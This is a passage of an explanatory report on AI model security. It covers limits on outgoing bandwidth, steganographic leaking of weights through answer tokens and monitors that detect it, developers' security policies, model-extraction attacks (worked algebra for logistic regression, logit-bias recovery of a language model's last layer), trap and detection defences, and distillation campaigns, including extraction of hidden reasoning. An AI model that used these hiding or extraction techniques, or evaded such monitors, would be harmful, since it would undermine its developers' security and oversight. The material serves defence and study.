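| Full file, one channel | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Half-size file, one channel | 11 hours | 46 days |
| Full file, ten channels | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Half-size file, ten channels | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |

The limit therefore has to cover all outgoing connections together. It also has to be enforced in hardware or on a separate machine, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a limit enforced by the server itself. Network limits do not prevent someone from physically stealing a disk that holds the weights.

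RAND's experts argued heatedly about these bandwidth limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Both views may be right for different services. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries some 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. An internal research system could work within that limit. A public service that sends out 1 TB of text a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second, and a limit that high would let an attacker send out the whole model in about a day.

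### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls the inference server might not need a separate connection to send out the weights, because the server already sends text to customers. Suppose the retailer's assistant could equally well tell a shopper that her parcel "should" or "will" arrive on Tuesday. A compromised server could pick "should" to send a 0 and "will" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a shopper could collect the answers and decode them. This is steganography, the hiding of a message inside harmless-looking data. Each answer reads normally, so filters that look for strange text won't detect a careful attacker.

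Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed to catch this by recomputing some of the answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same weights, the same text and the same seed should therefore pick the same tokens. The check works as follows:

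1. The API server, which is separate from the inference server, records each request, its answer and the seed.
2. A trusted computer picks some of these records at random, so that the attacker can't tell which answers it will check.
3. It runs the model on the request and answer together and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. This is cheaper than writing the answer again, because the computer can process all the positions at once.
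4. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose.

The match is never perfect because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which varies with how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding could change the token at only about 2% of positions, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to hide data there.

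In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through about 1 TB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% is an upper limit because it counts every token the check would accept, so a real attacker would probably get less data out. But the result depends on a trustworthy checking computer, logs that nobody can alter, and the weights having no other way out of the data centre.

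#### False alarms and very slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues scored individual tokens and left the operator to decide when to raise an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. Across 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest runs on all four models. It also missed every run by an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker chose only tokens the model ranked highly.

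Their replacement accumulates evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets the size of the bet. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If an honest server produces suspicious answers 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If half the answers are suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 14 answers.

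The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest server's score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that threshold, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, which differ in how large a mismatch has to be before it counts.

In every run, the new test caught the attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because they can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied, which is where honest rounding errors also change the token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test never caught this attacker within 250 answers, even when they hid data at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token.

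At that rate, leaking 1 TB would take about 260 trillion tokens, or almost three years for a service that sends 1 TB of text a day at four bytes per token. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore warn that such leaks may be too slow for bulk theft of weights but not for small secrets. Operators should keep keys and passwords off the inference server even if they check its answers.

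### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. Its October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, fake weight files to expose intruders, and sweeps of its premises for listening devices. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the ASL-3 standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the attackers it covers. Before that, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

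Anthropic's policy says that safety would likely require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Anthropic does promise "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched those projects by April 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement the required measures. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

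OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that High triggers security controls but that the 2025 version did not yet specify the response to Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is now preparing another version and has paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthens safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which includes a chapter on security, to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules.

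Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. Its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends protection at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

Outsiders can read these documents and see when a promise changes, but not whether the measures work or whether a spare copy of the weights is stored on a poorly protected machine. Anthropic plans to have independent reviewers examine its published Risk Reports, although it removes sensitive details before publication. OpenAI says that government agencies and safety organisations will test the capabilities of its Astra model, but those tests don't measure how hard the model would be to steal. Thiergart's personal guess in May 2025 was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving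 into SL3, with some much further behind. No company had published its level.

### Is SL5 worth the cost?

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible". It did not believe that anyone could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction.

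The two findings are compatible, because the new design gives up much of what a commercial service needs. It limits connections, keeps the software fixed and allows few people to enter. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The design also covers only trained models in operation, and researchers who train and modify models need much more freedom. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the claim that SL5 is possible still rests on engineering judgement.

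Thiergart's task force of about 40 people wants to give US developers the option of SL5 by about 2028. Thiergart expects this to require government help but thinks some government methods would not suit the industry, because security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and strict compartments would slow research too much. Thiergart also left open whether a developer could serve customers at all under SL5. SL5 is easiest to justify for a model so dangerous in the wrong hands that a state would make stealing it a top priority. For a model like the retailer's, SL5 would cost far more than the weights are worth.

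Openly released models reduce the benefit of keeping weights secret. If anyone can download a model that trails the best secret one by three months, stealing the secret model gives a thief only about a three-month lead, and a leak that takes 93 days delivers a model hardly better than the free ones. Rinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a slow leak may finish only after the model has lost its value. Limits on outgoing data, which slow such leaks, therefore protect a developer best when the field is moving quickly. They work less well for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has yet, because a thief could do great harm with even a short lead.

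Thiergart gives another reason to keep investing in security even if China catches up with the United States. Once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a rival would gain a great deal by secretly damaging a competitor's models or training data. Many of the measures that protect weights from theft, such as isolated storage and approval by several people, would also make such sabotage harder.

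## Model extraction through the prediction interface

A thief who can't reach the weight files can still try model extraction, which requires only an account that can send requests, and every shop that pays for the retailer's model has one.

### What makes a good copy

Answers alone can't reveal a model's exact weights, because many different sets of weights produce the same answers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that in a common type of network, doubling all the weights leading into one unit and halving those leading out changes none of the answers. They therefore judge a copy by its behaviour. Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the original, right or wrong, and a copy that agrees on every possible input is functionally equivalent. Task accuracy is how often the copy is correct.

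Suppose the retailer's fraud classifier judges 90 of 100 test orders correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 answers, including the ten mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Another copy might be just as accurate but make its ten mistakes on different orders. It would then disagree with the original on 20 orders, so its fidelity would be only 80%. A rival who wants to sell fraud scoring could use either copy. A fraudster needs the faithful one, because an order that gets past it will also get past the retailer's classifier.

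Full functional equivalence can be impossible to achieve in practice. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that respond to only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so an attacker could send an enormous number of queries without finding that part. A copy may also fail to match the original on ordinary inputs, even when the attacker knows how the original was trained. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the original model's training data and settings, and the best trained copy reached a fidelity of 93.4%.

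### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Some models are simple enough to solve with school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the resulting score into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees the probability can reverse the last step:

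score = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one constant, so the attacker needs *d* + 1 queries.

Suppose the retailer offers fraud scoring to smaller shops and returns probabilities. The classifier uses three features: the order's value in hundreds of dollars, whether the billing and delivery addresses differ, and whether the account is new. A dishonest shop sends four made-up orders.

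| Order | Probability returned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $100, same address, old account | 0.0067 | −5 |
| $200, same address, old account | 0.0180 | −4 |
| $100, different addresses, old account | 0.5000 | 0 |
| $100, same address, new account | 0.0474 | −3 |

Compared with the first order, an extra $100 adds 1 to the score, different addresses add 5, and a new account adds 2. The first order's score of −5 includes 1 for its own $100, so the constant is −6. The shop now has the whole classifier and can stop paying for it. The four orders have to differ enough to give four independent equations, since sending the same order four times would repeat one equation.

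Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and at most 113. This would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform at the time. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. Small neural networks needed more queries because their equations are not linear. Copying a network with 20 hidden units took 5,410 queries on average, and the copy agreed with the original on over 99.9% of tests.

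If the retailer returns only "block" or "accept", the shop learns whether the score is above zero but not its value, so it has to search for the order value at which the answer changes. Halving a range of about $1,000 ten times finds this limit to the nearest dollar. Three such searches, which take about 30 queries instead of four, would put the limit at $600 for an ordinary order, $100 with different addresses and $400 with a new account. The limits give the ratio of the three weights, 1 : 5 : 2, but not their size, because doubling all the weights and the constant would leave every label the same.

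In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the best attack of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the interface returned probabilities. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, those queries would still cost only about a dollar.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A large language model has too many weights and nonlinear steps for an attacker to solve it this way, but its last step is linear. The model condenses the context into a list of hidden numbers, whose length is called the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies these numbers by a table of weights to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, so the scores can't all vary independently.

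Imagine a model with a vocabulary of six tokens and a width of two. An attacker sends three prompts and sees every token's score.

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| parcel | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| shoes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| refund | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| today | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Column C is twice column B minus column A, so it adds no information. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because all six scores come from two hidden numbers. The width is the number of columns the attacker can collect before new ones stop adding information.

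Columns A and B also give the attacker a version of the final layer, though not quite the original, because the hidden numbers remain unknown. Mixing the two hidden numbers together and adjusting the final layer to compensate would leave all the scores unchanged. The attacker therefore recovers the layer only up to a linear transformation, in this case multiplication by an unknown two-by-two matrix.

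*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers steer the output by adding a bias to any token's score. The researchers gave four tokens at a time a bias large enough to push them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. They then took the difference between each token's log-probability and the reference token's, and subtracted the bias. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they could reconstruct the full set of scores.

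| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure, and they withheld the models' widths at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently discovered the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

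The attack recovers only the final layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers. In LLaMA 7B, an open model on which they tested the method, the final layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2% of the total, which is too little to run a competing service. The result matters mainly because nobody had previously extracted precise weights from a language model in commercial use.

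OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user noticed that since 3 March a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024. This blocks the attack that needed only a quarter of a query per score. However, a customer who can still set a bias can raise it until a token becomes the model's choice, and the bias required shows how far behind that token was. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, so extraction is still possible but takes about 15 times as many queries.

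### Copying behaviour

Most attackers do not need the original weights if they can train another model on the original's answers, as commercial distillation campaigns do on a very large scale. The copy can have a different architecture.

Because queries cost money, researchers have looked for the questions most useful for training a copy. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) copied models' ability to grade other models' answers, which developers use in testing and training. Its targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its main copies had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The attack used questions unlike those already asked, questions for which the copy's grades were uncertain, and questions that exposed a bias in the copy, such as raising an answer's grade when empty words were added.

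The attack also reused the original model's responses. It queried the model only for scores of single answers, then derived comparisons and rankings from those scores. Five scored answers to one question yield ten comparisons without another query. The copies reached up to 87.0% accuracy at choosing between two answers, compared with about 50% for guessing. Assigning exact grades was harder. With GPT-5.4 as the victim, one copy came within one point of the right score 59% of the time, against 49% for the best earlier method. These copies would be useful for cheap bulk grading, but they are far from functionally equivalent to the original.

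### Detecting extraction in traffic

A single extraction query usually looks harmless, so the detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) examines 1,500 queries at a time. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the batch as a whole differs from past traffic the operator believes to be honest. It raises an alarm when this difference exceeds 95% of the differences between honest batches.

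They tested it on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions and text based on Wikipedia. The normal queries came from chatbot conversations and standard language datasets.

| Share of attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

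Such methods can transfer badly to other types of data. PRADA, an older detector, was designed for attacks on image classifiers. When Liu and colleagues applied it unchanged to text, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

The new detector's false-alarm rate is low, but a service that receives 15 million queries a day would still get about 30 false alarms a day from 10,000 batches. If a batch mixes queries from several customers, the alarm also doesn't show which one is the attacker. The tests may have been easier than real monitoring, because a general chatbot's honest traffic is more varied than a dataset of film reviews.

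Liu and colleagues tested adaptive attackers, but only with one extraction method and one dataset. When the attacker chose queries that resembled normal traffic, the detection rate for batches containing 5% attack queries fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's agreement with the original also fell, from 78% to 70%. An attacker could instead contaminate, over time, the reference data that the detector uses to represent normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of this supposedly honest data, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches and almost none of the batches containing 5% attack queries.

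### Trap answers

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, propose Knowledge Trap, a defence that tries to waste the attacker's queries. It targets attackers who choose their next question from the topics in earlier answers. The defender prepares 1,500 questions and true answers on useless topics, such as the ancient theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The system scores each session for signs of extraction, such as long queries, words like "define" and sustained questioning. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds to each answer a sentence that mentions one of the useless topics. If the attacker asks about it, the reply leads to more of them.

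Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the victim and trained copies on 500 queries. Across five medical, financial and legal benchmarks, the trap reduced the copies' average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8%. A model that was never trained on GPT-4.1's answers will still agree with it on many exam questions because both answer correctly. Dai and Dong define the attacker's advantage as the gain from extraction, but their main results give only the final agreement, so it is hard to tell what share of that gain the trap removed.

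The system flagged none of 8,242 legitimate benchmark questions, but this depends on careful tuning of the threshold. Lowering it slightly caused the system to flag 1.3% of them. With a slightly higher threshold, the system reacted only after 115 queries, and the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 a little more often than it did without any defence.

Dai and Dong also tested several kinds of adaptive attacker. Some who tried to filter out irrelevant answers ended up with worse copies because they also discarded useful ones. Splitting the 500 queries across 20 sessions worked much better. The trap took about 22 queries to activate, which left only about three of each session's 25 queries exposed to it. The loss of agreement on medical questions shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 1.1, which is within the margin of error. Attackers who prepare all their questions in advance are also almost unaffected,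 since their questions don't depend on the model's answers.

### Preventing extraction and proving it afterwards

Rate limits work against attacks that need many queries. Recovering the final layer of a GPT-3.5 model would have taken up to 400 million queries, which would take 46 days at 100 queries a second. But no practical limit would stop a 41-query attack on a simple classifier. Sun and colleagues tested budgets of about 300 and 2,000 queries, which a business customer might send in a morning. An attacker can also open several accounts. To count queries across accounts, a provider would have to pool records of all its customers' queries, and Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates privacy risks.

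Each query reveals less when the outputs are coarser. If the retailer rounded its fraud probabilities to two decimal places, the dishonest shop would see 0.01 and 0.02 for the first two orders and calculate a weight of 0.70 for the order's value instead of 1. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it remained much more effective than one that used only labels. Rounding also gives honest customers less precise probabilities, for example when they need to decide which orders a person should review.

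For language models, the provider can withhold log-probabilities, remove the logit-bias feature or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding false dimensions to the final layer, and they made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024. These measures protect the weights, but they don't stop a customer from training a copy on the text of the answers. Altering the answers can backfire. In Dai and Dong's tests, one such defence reduced accuracy for honest users by 2.1% and, on one financial benchmark, raised the copy's agreement with the original model from 28.4% to 33.7%.

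A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider hides in its answers, such as using certain words slightly more often than usual. A model trained on enough of those answers may reproduce the pattern, and the provider can later test a suspected copy for it. Sun and colleagues describe watermarking mainly as a way to trace a copy to the original, because it doesn't prevent copying. Some attacks weaken the evidence by using the original's answers as a guide without training the copy to repeat them word for word. A grade from 1 to 10 also leaves few choices in which to hide a watermark. A positive test may not prove wrongdoing, since an honest developer could have trained on watermarked answers that other people posted online.

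Fingerprints identify a model by features it already has. Finlayson and colleagues use the space of possible scores as a fingerprint. In the six-token example, this space is all the mixtures of columns A and B. Models with different final layers have different spaces, so someone with enough detailed outputs can tell which model produced them. This could expose a company that runs stolen weight files, or a provider that quietly swaps one model for another. The method would not detect a copy trained on the model's answers, because that copy has its own final layer.

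The fingerprint test relies on the same detailed probabilities that make the final layer cheap to extract. A provider that hides them protects a small part of its model but makes it harder for customers to check what they are paying for. Finlayson and colleagues prefer that providers leave the probabilities available.

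## Distillation campaigns against commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse several Chinese companies of sending American models millions of requests through thousands of accounts and training their own models on the answers.

### What makes distillation adversarial

To distil a model, known as the "teacher", a developer sends it many prompts, stores each prompt with its answer, and trains a "student" model to answer in the same way. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer uses the grades for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from large models to small ones.

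Distillation becomes adversarial when the teacher model's owner forbids it in its terms of use. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines the practice as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's revised rules took effect on 20 November. They forbid customers from using its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model that would replace OpenAI's. The ban also covers people who do this work for someone else without training a model themselves.

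A single request rarely reveals that it is part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which a consultancy might also send for ordinary work. But Anthropic saw variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at the same times, which helped reveal the coordination.

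### The companies' accusations

In a post on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
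| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision, and later reasoning traces | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services that run networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

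Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A reseller's ordinary customers might switch to a better model just as quickly, so the metadata is stronger evidence. Outsiders can't check the metadata because Anthropic did not publish it, though publishing it would have shown the operators of later campaigns what to hide.

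Two other developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. Google reported that "commercially motivated" actors were sending its Gemini model thousands of prompts to learn how it works. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* notes that Google did not name any group.

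By September, Anthropic's count had risen to nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. Anthropic attributed 151 million of these, made between May and July, to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that this traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

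#### OpenAI's July campaign

On 30 September OpenAI disclosed a smaller, narrower campaign aimed at its model's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI returns to customers only in encrypted form. The attackers got a model to write out the protected text in a separate conversation, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the campaign began on 1 July with a few requests and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut it down, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

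At the peak, each user sent only about four prompts in two days, so no sensible limit on requests per account would have caught them. The prompt total is a count of attempts, and OpenAI has not published how many succeeded.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. It gave no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This attribution is weaker than the one Anthropic made in February, because Anthropic at least described the kind of evidence it had.

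#### Replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's allegations on 9 September. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. This responds to the general complaint about distillation but doesn't address the specific one about fraudulent accounts.

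DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge while *Nature* was reviewing its R1 paper, published in September 2025. The company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contain text written by other AI systems. Johnson asked Moonshot AI about the July campaign but printed no reply.

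### Testing the joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory of September 2026, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three US agencies claim that these companies extracted billions of tokens from US models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

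The advisory lists the models it says each company used, and some of these claims can be checked against public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| US model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Available before V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
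| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear; no products had exactly these names | Perhaps one of them |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At least eight of the 12 models came out too late to train the original V3 or R1. Three came out after mid-2025, when this distillation supposedly ended. The two that were certainly available, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did not produce the long reasoning traces that R1 became known for.

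The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 until December, so most of the listed models could have contributed to at least one update. But the advisory describes R1 as "released in early 2025", and its distillation dates don't fit the later updates of V3 either. DeepSeek may well have sent traffic to the listed models, but the list can't support the claim that this traffic produced the models that made DeepSeek famous.

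Moonshot's list has a different problem because it includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a licence that permits this kind of use. The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3 is more serious, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does mention one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos class of models.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report gave that figure as the cost of the final training run only, excluding earlier research and experiments. Newspapers often treated it as the whole cost of the model, so the correction is useful whether or not the distillation claim is true.

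The advisory is not fully independent of the companies' own disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), and both would benefit if customers and politicians attributed their rivals' progress to copying.

### What a count of exchanges shows

The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much a campaign extracted, because an exchange can be a one-line question or a long step in a programming task. MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek (13 million versus 150,000), but it didn't necessarily gain 90 times as much. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers, and a grade is only a few tokens long.

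Some of the traffic may not have been distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development. Using a coding assistant through a false account breaks Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't by itself transfer any ability to another model.

Comparing the counts with the size of a training set also doesn't show how much the exchanges could help a developer, because developers do most of their distillation after pretraining, when much smaller datasets can have a large effect. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But DeepSeek taught smaller open models to reason with about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, according to its R1 paper, so even 150,000 good exchanges could matter.

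Measuring how much the harvested data improved a student model would require training two copies of it, one with the data and one without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models. The published evidence makes it likely that several of them collected a great deal of data from US models, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

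Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, while they work towards an answer. When a model fixes a programming error, the trace might record that it tried one approach, ran a test that failed and tried another. The final answer contains only the corrected code. A student model trained on the trace can learn how to search for a solution, which it would have to work out for itself if it were trained only on the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full trace and usually show a summary.

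Anthropic compared full traces with summaries by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points. It is harder to tell how much of the 71.8% came from training on Claude's output, since that depends on how well the student could program beforehand.

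OpenAI ran a similar comparison for OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November. A model of its Astra class carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one student on summaries of the reasoning and an otherwise identical student on the full text, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. Two benchmarks measured their hacking skills at different budgets, meaning how much text a student could produce on a task. The largest budget was about 520,000 weighted tokens. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores:

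| Benchmark and conditions | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, largest budget, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, budget of about 16,000 tokens, after | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

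Full traces helped at the largest budget but hurt at the small one, perhaps because the student trained on them had learned to reason at length and used up the small budget before finishing. OpenAI concludes that large amounts of exact reasoning can teach skills beyond the original tasks. It has tested only one kind of student so far and plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

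Hiding a reasoning trace also protects less than it seems to. In work published in March 2026, researchers trained a model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from what the provider shows, such as the answer and a summary. Training on these reconstructed traces raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 56.8% to 77.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The reconstructed text didn't have to match the hidden original to be useful. The result also supports the providers' view that detailed reasoning makes good training data.

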